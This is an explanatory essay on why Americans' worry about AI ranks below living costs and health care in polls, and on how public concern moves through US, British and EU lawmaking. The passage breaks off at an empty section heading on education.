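# Public concern about AI and political priority: why worry about AI ranks below everyday issues and how often it becomes law

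## How public concern can become law

Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life, while 9% were more excited than concerned. Far fewer people name AI as the country's main problem or as the issue that decides their vote. The European Union has a general AI law, but members of the US Congress elected in 2024 mostly promoted the technology and declined to pass bills restricting it, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

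### Two kinds of AI risk

People who say they worry about AI may mean very different things. Some mean present harms, which families and workers already face or expect soon, such as chatbots that give children dangerous advice, fraud with cloned voices, electricity bills that customers blame on data centers, and lost jobs. Others mean catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass harm because somebody misuses it, for example to design a pathogen, or because people lose control of it. That danger comes mainly from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The two categories overlap somewhat, since present harms can also involve predictions. Worry about jobs, for example, is partly a forecast. CBS News (2026) found that a majority of Americans expect AI to take jobs away, and most of those people presumably still have their jobs.

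Voters and lawmakers can act on AI's present harms without addressing catastrophic risk. Personal experience and self-interest both influence which issues people put first, according to Good Authority, a political science site for general readers. A household whose power bill has jumped has both reasons to care, while nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe.

Some legislators may also have doubted that the danger was real. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, which campaigns against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), cites an unnamed policy adviser who thought in June 2025 that Congress, with important exceptions, did not believe AI companies' claims to be working on superintelligence. This is one person's impression, reported by campaigners, and it predates the events of 2026, so it deserves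 little weight by itself.

A law aimed at one kind of AI risk can leave another unaddressed. Age checks on chatbots would address a parent's complaint, but reducing the risk that a model helps someone build a bioweapon would require a different measure, such as mandatory testing of frontier models for bioweapons knowledge. A count of "AI laws" therefore can't show which worry legislators acted on. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that the bills congressional Democrats are preparing for 2027 cover both independent testing of advanced systems and consumer protection.

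### Concern, salience and priority

Concern is how worried people say they are when a pollster asks them about AI directly. They don't have to weigh one worry against another, so they can say they are very concerned about ten things at once. Salience is how much an issue is on a person's mind and weighs in their political choices. It is limited because people have limited time and attention. Good Authority points out that a recession can push immigration out of voters' minds even when nothing about immigration has changed. An issue's priority ranking is its place when people must choose among issues and cannot rate all of them highly.

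A little algebra helps to show how these come apart. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, started from a standard model of voting in which each person gives each issue a weight *b*, and the weights add up to 1. Let *S* be what the person wants on that issue and *Q* what they are getting. In the simplest version, the size of the issue as an "important problem" is

*b* × |*S* − *Q*|

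and the person's *most* important problem is whichever issue has the largest product.

Suppose a voter gives living costs a weight of 0.5, health care 0.4 and AI 0.1, and that the gaps between what the voter wants and gets are 3, 1 and 8 on a common scale. Multiplying each weight by its gap gives living costs a score of 1.5, health care 0.4 and AI 0.8. The voter is least satisfied on AI, and may well tell a pollster so, but names living costs as the main problem. If prices then ease and the gap on living costs shrinks to 1, the score for living costs falls to 0.5 and AI ranks first with 0.8, although the voter cares no more about AI than before.

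AI can move up or down a ranking for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Wlezien's evidence supports at least part of this. In Gallup polls from 1973 to 2000, more Americans named economic problems when the economy weakened. How much weight people give each issue is much harder to observe. Using British data, Jennings and Wlezien tested whether asking about the most important *issue* instead of the most important problem gives a better measure. They found the answers strikingly similar and concluded that researchers still lack an effective measure of importance. A low rank for AI is therefore weaker evidence of indifference than it looks. People may give AI little weight, or they may just have more pressing problems, such as paying the rent.

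### From a worry to a statute

Roughly six things have to happen between a citizen's worry and a law that responds to it:

1. People hold an opinion about what government should do. Worry with no demand attached gives a legislator nothing to vote for.
2. The opinion is salient, so that people remember it when they think about politics.
3. It affects how they vote, or they apply pressure in other ways, such as donations, letters and protests.
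4. Politicians notice, and decide that responding is worth the trouble.
5. The matter gets a place on the legislative agenda, the limited set of matters to which a legislature gives hearings, debate and votes.
6. A bill survives its opponents and the veto points, meaning the stages at which some person or group can stop it.

A loss at any step stops the process. A poll showing 80% support establishes that the opinion exists, but that support may have no effect on the later steps. Good Authority gives gun control and immigration reform in the United States as examples. Polls show majority support for both, but the opponents include issue publics, minorities who care enough about one issue to follow it and vote on it. Politicians lose votes by opposing these minorities, but often not by disappointing a majority that cares less. The same mechanism could favor AI laws. A few percent of voters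 who reliably voted against politicians for inaction on AI might achieve more than a large majority who merely dislike that inaction.

The steps also affect each other and do not always happen in this order. A jump in salience makes several of them easier at once. Hearings come late in the list, but they can raise a subject's salience by exposing the press and the public to it. When politicians talk a lot about border security, more voters come to see it as urgent. Research is mixed on how far politicians can create attention rather than use attention that events have already created.

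Officials and experts can also begin the process without pressure from voters, but their interest is not steady either. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone recalls that Britain hosted an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023. Two summits later, in Paris in early 2025, the event was called the "AI Action Summit", and US vice president JD Vance said there that he had not come to discuss AI safety. Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggests two ways to make progress when interest is low. One is to propose measures that officials want for other reasons. For example, government teams that can assess what new models can do also appeal to people who care about national security. The other is to draft regulation that has no chance of passing now, so that it is ready if an incident changes political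 attitudes.

This is an advocate's advice and comes with no evidence that it works. But Britain did set up its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, without an act of Parliament. A binding statute is harder to get because it needs time on the agenda and enough votes, and the rules for both differ a good deal between the United States, Britain and the EU.

### The United States

Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives with 435 members and the Senate with 100, and both must pass the same text before it goes to the president. Most bills fail long before that point. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains that each committee receives far more bills than it can examine. The committee's chair, a member of the majority party, chooses which ones get a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which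 members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. In the House, majority party leaders then decide which bills reach the floor. A bill that has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress lapses.

A united House majority can pass more or less what it wants. In the Senate, no rule lets a simple majority end debate on most questions, so opponents can filibuster, which means blocking a vote by prolonging debate or using other delaying tactics. To end a filibuster, supporters need a vote for "cloture", which normally takes 60 senators. Opponents can filibuster most bills twice, first over whether to take up the bill and then over the bill itself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*, the threat of a filibuster may be enough to stop the majority leader from calling up a bill, or to make its supporters accept changes they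 dislike. A bill can fail this way without any senator voting against it, which makes it hard for voters worried about AI to know whom to blame.

The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Overrides are rare, so Congress usually has to accommodate the president's position well before the final vote.

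Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections and, according to *Senate Dems' brewing filibuster debate* (Phillips, 2026), will hold 56 Senate seats in 2027. Even if all 56 agree on an AI bill, they need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes required to end a filibuster. They could try to change that rule, as senators did for nominations in 2013 and 2017, but *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) reports that the party is divided over it. Changing the rule also would not affect the president's veto power. President Trump's administration favors a hands-off policy on AI, and on election night he posted a picture of a red hat with the word "VETO" on it.

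*Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) puts AI high on the new majority's list of priorities. *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (Freking, 2026), however, reports that House leaders plan early votes on Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes), insurance subsidies, ending the war with Iran, and tariffs, with AI and data centers to follow later. I don't think the two accounts really conflict.

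Any member can introduce an AI bill on the first day of the session with almost no effort. But committee time and floor votes are scarce, and leaders have promised the first floor votes to health care.

Public concern can also become law through state legislatures. Each works on its own calendar, and most state chambers pass ordinary bills by simple majority, which the governor then signs or vetoes. A state law binds companies that do business in the state, so a large state can change how a company behaves across the country. Congress can override state laws by passing a federal law on the same subject, which is called preemption. While Congress is deadlocked, states remain free to act, and companies that dislike the resulting laws have a reason to want a federal one.

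### Britain

A British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, and the monarch does not veto bills, so a bill that ministers want usually passes. Persuading ministers to give a bill time is harder. The standing order in UK Parliament's *Arrangement of public business* gives government business precedence at every sitting, with listed exceptions. Each session, the opposition parties get 20 days, backbenchers (members with no government or opposition post) get 35, and bills from individual members get priority on 13 Fridays. In *Taking Back Control*, Russell and Gover describe the Commons agenda as "unusually executive-dominated" by international standards.

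Departments compete for the parliamentary time that the government controls. A cabinet committee judges their bids on priority and readiness, and usually receives about twice as many bids as there are slots, according to the UK government's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025). Government bills tend to get no more than a third of the time in the Commons chamber. Until a bill has a slot, ministers may say only that they will legislate "when parliamentary time allows", which commits them to no date. The King's Speech announces the program at the start of each session, roughly once a year. Bills that are unfinished when the session ends are dropped, except for government bills that the government has arranged to carry over, according to the Office of the Leader of the House of Commons' *Guide to Parliamentary Work* (2024).

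An AI bill in Britain has to compete with other departments' bills, such as those on housing or policing, mostly out of public view. Voters' worries affect the outcome to the extent that ministers expect them to matter at an election. A bill also has a better chance if it is ready, which is a reason to follow Whittlestone's advice to draft early.

### The European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposes nearly all EU laws. Governments, the European Parliament and citizens' initiatives can ask it for a proposal. The Commission may refuse but must explain why, according to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*. Voters do not elect the Commission directly, and it can start work on a law that few people outside Brussels are thinking about.

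The Parliament and the Council must then agree on the same text. Voters elect the Parliament's 720 members. According to the European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*, a committee appoints a "rapporteur", a member who drafts the Parliament's position and leads its negotiations, and the Parliament can approve its position at first reading by a simple majority of votes cast. In the Council, ministers from the 27 member states vote. Approval requires at least 15 states with at least 65% of the EU's population, and an abstention counts as a vote against. The Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* adds that a blocking minority needs at least four states, so the three largest countries cannot stop a law by themselves.

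Negotiators from the three institutions do much of the bargaining in informal meetings called trilogues. The two lawmaking bodies adopt more than 85% of laws at first reading or at the start of the second. But first reading has no deadline, so a disputed proposal can stay there indefinitely. No single officeholder has a veto like the American president's, but if voters in one country change their minds about AI, they can replace only one of 27 governments and their own country's members of the Parliament. Weakening an existing law is also slow because it requires a new Commission proposal and agreement from both bodies.

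## How polls measure concern and priority

The gap between how much AI worries people and how high they rank it depends heavily on the question. Pollsters mainly ask people to rate a worry, support or oppose a policy, rate the importance of several issues, or name a single issue. In 2026, results ranged from 91% of Americans who called AI safeguards important to 1% of voters in competitive districts who wanted Congress to put AI first. Both figures can be accurate because the questions measure different things.

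### Two AP-NORC polls in one autumn

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, run a joint polling center that asked about AI in two polls two weeks apart. On September 24–28, AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". On October 8–12, AP-NORC interviewed another 1,119 adults, with a margin of error of 3.9 points. Sanders and Catalini (2026) report in *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* that about 4 in 10 registered voters said new laws regulating AI should be one of the highest priorities for the next Congress, while about 8 in 10 said the same of lowering the cost of living.

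The difference between the 64% and the 4 in 10 isn't a reliable measure of the gap, because the 64% covers all adults, the 4 in 10 covers only registered voters, and the questions differ in substance. A person may think AI is moving too fast and still not want a new law, perhaps because they doubt that Congress would write a good one. The comparison within the October poll is more reliable because the same voters rated AI laws and living costs on the same scale, and about twice as many prioritized living costs as AI laws.

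Voters did not have to choose between goals on that scale, though. Sanders and Catalini give results for eight goals. Besides living costs and AI laws, these are ending the war with Iran (about 7 in 10), reducing the budget deficit and finding common ground between the parties (about half each), investigating the Trump administration (about 4 in 10), ending military aid to Israel (about 3 in 10) and supporting Trump's agenda (about 2 in 10). The eight shares add up to roughly 380%, so the average voter called nearly four of the goals a highest priority. Many of the 4 in 10 who said this about AI laws would presumably have put another goal first.

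However, AI laws did as well as investigations of the administration, which 4 in 10 voters supported. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, had already named oversight of the administration among the party's top priorities, so a goal can evidently become a top party priority with that level of support. It helps if the supporters are the party's own voters, and about 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the investigations.

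AP-NORC also asked in October which issues were among the most important to people's vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care, 64% for the Iran war and 35% for AI. These figures are probably for registered voters, because EconoTimes' *Poll Finds Economy and Cost of Living Tie as Top Midterm Issues* (2026) reports 62% for the war among all adults. Two differently worded questions in the same poll put AI at 35% and about 40%, so it is less likely that either wording produced an unusual result.

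### Rating a worry

People report many worries in polls because they don't have to choose among them. Each year the polling company Gallup asks Americans how much they worry about a range of national problems. In 2026 a majority had at least some worry about every one of the 16 problems listed, and on average 43% worried "a great deal" about each, according to *Healthcare Tops U.S. Domestic Concerns as Overall Worry Declines, Gallup Finds* (2026), from the insurance agency Word & Brown. A pollster could therefore report that most Americans are worried about almost any issue, including AI.

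Worry ratings are more useful when the pollster asks about several issues and reports only the strongest answer. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) did this for Pew in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, surveying 3,554 adults on July 6–12. They found that 49% were "very concerned" about the role of AI in the economy. More were very concerned about the prices of gasoline (56%) and electricity (54%), and large majorities were very concerned about the costs of health care, food and housing. Fewer were very concerned about people who want work being unable to find it (44%) or about the stock market (18%).

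So fewer people worried about AI than about household bills, even when they didn't have to choose between the two. But the gap was fairly small, and more people worried about AI than about unemployment. Pew's question also covered only AI's role in the economy, so people whose main fear was a bioweapon or a chatbot talking to their child had no obvious way to report it.

The wording of a question can considerably increase the concern a poll reports. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* describes a survey by Blue Rose Research, the firm of the Democratic pollster David Shor. Nearly four in five people were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses due to AI, and more than three in four were concerned about AI eliminating entire industries before alternatives became available. These questions describe a harm and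 then ask whether it is concerning, so it would be odd to answer no. Pew's phrase, "the role of artificial intelligence (AI) in the economy", leaves people to decide whether there is any harm. Pew's 49% also counts only people who were very concerned, whereas the Blue Rose figures appear to include milder concern. The 30-point gap between the two polls is therefore weak evidence of a real difference in opinion.

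Pew's finding that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI comes from another kind of question, in which people weigh two feelings about the same technology. This kind of question is less likely to overstate concern, because people who are equally concerned and excited can say so. But it does not compare AI with other issues, so it cannot show where AI ranks among them.

### Supporting a policy

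Support for regulating AI is higher still. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults on September 24–27, 2026, 91% considered AI guardrails important and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development, according to EconoTimes. In AP-NORC's September poll, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives about the same share for protecting US workers. *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that most voters in an October Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted new AI regulations and thought Congress and the Trump administration were not taking the risks seriously enough.

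Respondents can agree with any of this without specifying what a guardrail would forbid, who would pay for it, or which other bill Congress should drop to make time. The word "guardrails" also makes refusal sound reckless. Quinnipiac's second question did mention a tradeoff, slower development, and support was still 86%. But this is a weaker test than it looks because most Americans think AI is developing too fast, so many of them see slower development as a benefit.

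Blue Rose posed a harder choice by asking whether the federal government should help workers who lose their jobs to AI, or give US companies incentives to stay ahead of other countries even if this eliminated jobs. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 67% chose helping workers, compared with 50% of Trump voters. Overall, nearly 60% chose it, which is still a clear majority but well below 91%. The subject may explain some of the difference, since people who want safety standards do not necessarily want a program for displaced workers.

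Policy support reflects more than politeness. If people simply approved of every worthy goal a pollster read out, all the goals would get roughly equal support. But in AP-NORC's September poll, about 8 in 10 considered human control of AI highly important, while only about half said the same of promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Americans seem to prefer control to speed, but the poll doesn't measure how much else they would give up for it.

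Questions about a specific local decision are closer to a choice people might have to act on. Quinnipiac found that 72% opposed building an AI data center in their community and 21% supported it. Opponents know roughly what they are opposing and can say so at a planning meeting. But they may object because of noise, water or electricity prices, so their opposition is poor evidence of what they think about testing frontier models.

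### Rating issues for importance

Pollsters can also show people a set of issues that includes AI and ask how important each one is to their vote. People then rate AI alongside other issues, although they may still rate everything highly. The results depend on how the pollster labels the highest rating.

Polls about the economy in October 2026 show how the wording of an answer affects results. Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, reports for Pew that 84% of registered voters called the economy "very important" to their vote. Khatib (2026), in *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices*, reports that 50% of registered voters called it "extremely important", the same share as for health care. The gap reflects the stronger word "extremely" rather than a large difference in how much voters cared about the economy. Khatib describes Pew's 84% as "extremely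 important" too, which makes two compatible results look contradictory.

The 50% figures appear to come from Gallup. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found the same order in Gallup's October 1–19 survey of registered voters, with the economy, health care and the Iran war ranked highest. EconoTimes reports that 47% of those voters rated the situation in Iran extremely important and 30% gave data-center construction the same rating.

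Gallup's 30% for data centers and AP-NORC's 35% for AI are better compared with the economy's score in the same kind of question than with each other. Data centers score about 60% as high as the economy, if the 50% figure for the economy is Gallup's, while AI scores about 40% as high in the AP-NORC poll. One possible reason is that data centers have a committed minority of opponents who readily choose the strongest answer. Another is that Gallup's stricter scale lowers the scores of issues that nearly everybody considers important as a matter of course. Two polls are too few to show whether either explanation is right.

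Some people also give high ratings more readily than others. Saad found that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. A Democrat who rates AI as extremely important may therefore be expressing general alarm with Trump in office, and may rate eight other issues just as highly. Counting how many issues each person rates above AI would correct for this, but pollsters usually publish only the totals for each issue.

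Asking how important an issue is to someone's vote also has a problem, because an issue can matter greatly to them without helping them choose between candidates. In Pew's July poll, 51% of adults said they agreed with neither party on AI policy, the highest share among the 12 policy areas. The budget deficit was next, at 33%. Ortutay and Sanders also report that few Americans think either party has an advantage on AI, although 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. A voter who cares about AI but sees no difference between the parties could sensibly leave it off a list of issues that affect their vote.

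Some pollsters rank issues by their ratings. Blue Rose placed AI 29th out of 39. The ten issues below it included guns, climate change, child care, gas prices and abortion, according to Gizmodo. Guns and abortion get a lot of attention in American politics, so a low rank doesn't mean an issue is neglected. A rank also depends on how the pollster divides up the list. Blue Rose counted child care and gas prices separately, though both are living costs. When a list has several living-cost items, AI can rank below each of them even though they reflect one worry. Ranks also don't show how far apart issues are, and 20th and 29th place could differ by a single point.

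### Naming one issue

AI polls lowest when people may pick only one issue. Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, interviewed 1,500 likely voters in competitive House districts on May 5–14 for its *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026). It offered them 23 issues and asked which was "the most important issue that Congress should make a top priority". Inflation and the cost of living came first with 16%, followed by government corruption with 15% and threats to democracy with 12%. About 15 people, or 1%, chose AI.

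Single-choice questions hide second priorities. If every voter ranked AI second, it would score zero. In May 2026, Navigator also asked voters in these districts for their second choice. Counting both choices raised health care from 4% to 10% and inflation from 16% to 30%, but raised AI only from 1% to 2%, so few of these voters had AI among their top two priorities. The question could not distinguish voters who ranked AI third from those who ranked it last.

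AI was the first choice of 1% of respondents, the same share as education, abortion, taxes, housing and foreign affairs. Gun violence got less. Each person could choose only one of 23 options, so most issues were bound to score low. The result is good evidence that few people would put AI first, but it doesn't show that politicians can safely ignore AI, since education and taxes scored just as low.

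The options a survey lists can affect how many people choose each one. In four earlier rounds of Navigator's survey, between 22% and 30% chose "threats to democracy". In May 2026 Navigator added "integrity of elections" and "reining in government overreach" to the list, and the share for threats to democracy was 12%. The two new options got 5% and 6%, which brings the total for the three to 23%, within the earlier range. It looks very much as if one concern had been split among three options, each of which ranked lower than the original had. This isn't proof, because Navigator had also changed the set of districts and opinion may have shifted.

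Pew ran a more direct test in July. It asked half its sample which one issue they would most like to hear candidates for Congress discuss, and let them answer in their own words. The other half got the same question with five issues to choose from, none of them AI, and a space to write in another.

| Issue | In their own words (1,793 adults) | From a list (1,761 adults) |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | 27% | 47% |
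| Health care | 4% | 19% |
| Immigration | 7% | 14% |
| Foreign policy | 4% | 5% |
| Education | 1% | 5% |
| Government ethics or Trump | 11% | 3%, written in |
| Technology or AI | 2% | Not offered |
| Don't know or no answer | 27% | 2% |

People chose health care nearly five times as often when they saw it on a list as when they answered in their own words. Far fewer people gave no answer when shown the list, but this explains little of the increase, since health care had about 6% even among those who named an issue in their own words. Most of the rest presumably comes from people who cared about health care but would not have thought of it without the list. Leaving government ethics and Trump off the list had the opposite effect, reducing their share from 11% to 3%. A list without AI would therefore hide most of whatever support AI had.

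AI's score might have jumped as health care's did if Pew had listed it, but listing an issue does not always raise its score, as foreign policy shows. Navigator did list AI, with little effect. The length of the list also seems to matter. Health care scored 19% on Pew's list of five but 4% on Navigator's list of 23, the same as when Pew's respondents had to think of it themselves. AI's scores of 1% and 2% come from formats in which even health care gets only 4%, so comparing them with the economy's 47% from a short list exaggerates how far behind AI is.

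Poll results on living costs are also unstable. Just before the election, 48% of registered voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,765 adults called the cost of living their top issue, according to *Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections* (Lange, 2026). That is about three times Navigator's 16% and the 15% of registered voters who raised living costs or affordability in their own words in Daniller and colleagues. Some of the increase may be real, since energy prices rose over the year. But because the share can triple between question formats, nobody can state exactly how far living costs lead AI.

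The survey format may also affect whether people name an issue. In Pew's July poll, which most people answered online, 27% gave no issue when asked for one in their own words. When Pew put a similar question to registered voters by telephone in June 2018, only 5% did not answer. The two polls covered different groups, but it is also easier to skip a question online than to give an interviewer no answer.

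Changes in question format can also produce false trends. Since June 2025, YouGov has shown Americans a list of issues and asked, "Which of these is the most important issue for you?" Before that, respondents rated each issue's importance, then chose among those they had rated equally important. The older format made them consider every issue before choosing, but now they can pick the first familiar one they see. A difference between an issue's scores in early 2025 and 2026 may therefore reflect the new format rather than a change in public opinion.

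### What a "most important problem" measures

The most-important-problem question asks people to name the main problem facing the country. Even with a perfect list, the answers would be hard to interpret because, as Wlezien's formula implies, they mix an issue's weight with the gap between what people want and what they are getting.

The formula helps explain why the formats give such different results, and why none of those results can be worked out from the others. AP-NORC's question about the pace of AI shows only the direction of the gap, where 64% want less speed than they are getting and 8% want more. It counts a person who finds AI slightly too fast the same as one who is terrified. Pew's "very concerned" answer comes closer to measuring the size of the gap. Questions about how important an issue is to people's vote are meant to measure the weight, though people may well have the size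 of the gap in mind when they answer. When people are asked to name one problem, they name the issue for which the size of the gap multiplied by the weight is largest.

Gasoline is a recent example of a widening gap. Between January and July 2026, the share of Americans who were very concerned about gas prices rose from 34% to 56%, after the United States took military action against Iran. Gas became more expensive in those six months, but drivers probably did not start to see it as a more important part of their lives.

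Asking people to name the most important "problem" may especially understate their concern about catastrophic AI risk, because a loss of control over AI is a possible future event rather than a present difficulty like a high electricity bill. A person could consider loss of control the most serious danger of the century and still answer "prices" when asked what is wrong with the country now. Pollsters can ask about the most important *issue* instead, but this may not help much, since Jennings and Wlezien found that the two wordings drew very similar answers in Britain. Their comparison did not concern AI, though, and a danger that lies mostly in the future could be an exception.

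### AI worries under other headings

When people answer in their own words, someone has to sort the answers into categories, and a worry about AI can easily end up in a different one. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern about AI was that people, including him, could lose their jobs. He could picture driverless trucks on the highway day and night. If a pollster asked Theusch to name the country's main problem and he said "jobs", the answer would go under the economy. If he said "self-driving trucks", it might go under technology. The same thing happens when people choose from a list, where someone in his position could reasonably pick "jobs and the economy" over "artificial intelligence".

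Pew's July results allow a rough check on how much this matters. Only 1% of adults named jobs when asked to say in their own words which issue they wanted candidates to discuss. Even if all those answers were really about AI, moving them to the technology and AI category would raise it from 2% to 3%. That category may also include complaints about social media or phones, in which case AI's own share was below 2% before the move.

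Some concern about AI could also be counted under prices. Living costs and affordability made up 14% of answers to Pew's open-ended question, and some respondents may have been thinking of electricity bills that they blame on data centers. In Navigator's survey, 16% named utilities as one of the two costs that troubled them most, but the polls do not show how many of them connected the bill with AI. If a fifth of Pew's living-cost answers were about data centers, which seems a generous guess, AI would gain about three points and pass health care but remain far behind the economy, at 24%.

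## Why health care, living costs and education come first

Voters tend to rank an issue high when it costs them money, when something often reminds them of it, when they know of a remedy, when they can name an official to blame, and when the people who depend on it or work in it are organized. Health care in the United States meets all of these conditions, while AI so far meets few of them. Education is a less clear case, because it ranks as low as AI in some polls but legislators deal with it every year.

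### Health care in 2025 and 2026

Health care became a higher priority for Americans while Congress was reducing support for it. A law of July 2025 cut Medicaid, and extra tax credits that lowered insurance premiums under the Affordable Care Act were due to end on January 1, 2026. A dispute over the credits led to the longest government shutdown in US history. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) reports a poll from December 4–8, 2025, that let 1,146 adults name, in their own words, up to five problems for the government to work on. Of these adults, 41% named health care, up from 33% a year earlier. The margin of error was 4 points, and if the earlier poll had a similar one, chance alone would seldom produce an eight-point rise. AI was not among the ten most common specific answers, the tenth of which was taxes, at 13%.

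Direct losses probably explain only part of the rise. An estimated 7.3 million people, about 2% of the population, would lose ACA coverage in 2026 (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Many more faced higher premiums, but few had begun to pay them by early December because the credits were still in force. News of the shutdown, however, had reached nearly everyone.

People were still worried about health costs in mid-January, after the credits had ended, when KFF, a health policy research organization, polled 1,426 adults. SSRS (2026), a survey company, reports that 32% were "very worried" about affording health care, compared with 24% for food, 23% for housing, 22% for utilities and 17% for gasoline and other transport. More than 4 in 10 voters said health costs would have a major impact on their vote, according to KFF's *Health Care Costs Tops the Public’s Economic Worries* (2026).

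*Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Gracia and Shepard, 2026) reports similar results from a larger Pew survey of 5,103 adults on April 20–26. In it, 73% called the affordability of health care a "very big problem" for the country, up 6 points from February 2025. Only the role of money in politics ranked higher, at 74%. Inflation was at 66%. Pew's list of 13 problems included neither AI nor education, so the survey can't show how either would have ranked.

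### Costs and reminders

People experience health care costs directly, through monthly premiums and at the pharmacy. Many adults have trouble paying, carry medical debt, or delay or skip care because of the price, according to KFF's *A Preview of the Role Health Care May Play*.

People are reminded of living costs even more often, because they see prices whenever they shop. In AP-NORC's open-ended polls, the share naming inflation fell from 29% to 17% between 2024 and 2025, while the share naming their personal finances or the cost of living rose from 8% to 18%. Many people seem to have been describing the same bills in different words, though the shares can't simply be added together because some people may have named both. By April, after fuel prices had risen, transport costs had become as common a worry as health care, which worried 64% of adults at least somewhat, according to SSRS (2026).

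People rarely get a bill because of AI. They come across it often, but mostly as a tool they have chosen to use, which reminds them of its benefits. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups whose members rated messages about AI as they heard them. The message that AI is making people dumber, for example, did poorly because users didn't think it was making *them* dumber, though they were much more willing to believe it of children.

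However, an issue can rank high without regular costs or reminders. Immigration was the most common specific answer in AP-NORC's December poll, at 44%, and 60% of Republicans named it. Few of them can have been paying a visible household cost for it. News coverage and political conflict can evidently push an issue to the top, so AI need not rank low just because households get no monthly bill for it.

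### A remedy and someone to blame

When the ACA credits ended, voters had an obvious remedy, which was to restore credits that had existed a few weeks earlier, and someone to blame. News From The States reports that two-thirds of respondents in KFF's January poll thought Congress had done the wrong thing by letting the credits end, and that 80% of these, or slightly more than half of all respondents, put most of the blame on President Trump or Republicans in Congress.

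Partisan blame can change how serious a problem seems even when people face similar costs. In May 2024, with a Democratic president, 80% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats told Pew that inflation was a very big problem. By April 2026, with a Republican president, the figures were 55% and 74%. Concern about health costs also rose recently among Democrats, from 73% to 85%, but stayed at about 60% among Republicans. Opposition to Trump probably explains some of health care's high rank.

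AI gets less of this partisan boost because half of adults agree with neither party on it. People may also not see the damage from AI as political. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes focus groups whose members cared deeply about losing work to AI but rarely connected this with political action. They often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

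Many people want politicians to act on AI without having a particular remedy in mind. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Most participants read a made-up politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation, while a control group read none. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points. But it raised support for particular measures, such as regulation or redistribution, only slightly, and the optimistic statement raised it about as much.

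The statements did not make people more willing to act either. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign a petition. The optimistic statement lowered this by about 3 percentage points and the balanced one by 3.5, while the pessimistic one had no significant effect. Only about 3% of all participants went on to sign. Two months later, the statements no longer had a detectable effect on policy preferences. Reading a single page of text is very different from experiencing a political campaign, and the survey predates most of the events that have since put AI in the news. Still, the results are some evidence that politicians can't create demand for an AI law just by talking about the danger.

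Data centers are different because residents who expect higher power and water bills can ask the local authority to refuse permission, and they know whom to blame if it doesn't. *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur, counts more than 800 community groups in 49 states organizing against data center projects. It contrasts a petition in a small Pennsylvania town, which gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data center, with a London protest in February 2026 by PauseAI, which campaigns against extinction risk. The protest was PauseAI's largest ever and drew about 300 people. These numbers exaggerate the difference in commitment, since signing a petition is far easier than traveling to a march, but the petitioners also had better reason to expect results.

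### Organized users and workers

Organizations can keep an issue in front of legislators when the public is thinking about something else. In US health care, these include hospitals, insurers, doctors' associations, nurses' unions and AARP, a lobby for older Americans with tens of millions of members. They disagree on many issues, but a proposed cut to Medicaid or Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, gives many of them a reason to call their representatives at the same time.

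People affected by AI are harder to bring together. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion between Hollywood writers who strike over AI clauses, communities that oppose a data center, and researchers who study superintelligence. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a British group that researches protest movements, told Transformer that the climate movement's varied groups work well together because they share the goal of slowing and reversing global heating. Groups concerned about AI have no such shared goal. A law limiting the use of scripts as training data might satisfy the writers, but it would not address a data center's use of a town's water. Some AI safety advocates do not want a broad alliance because they expect it to adopt bad proposals.

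### Education

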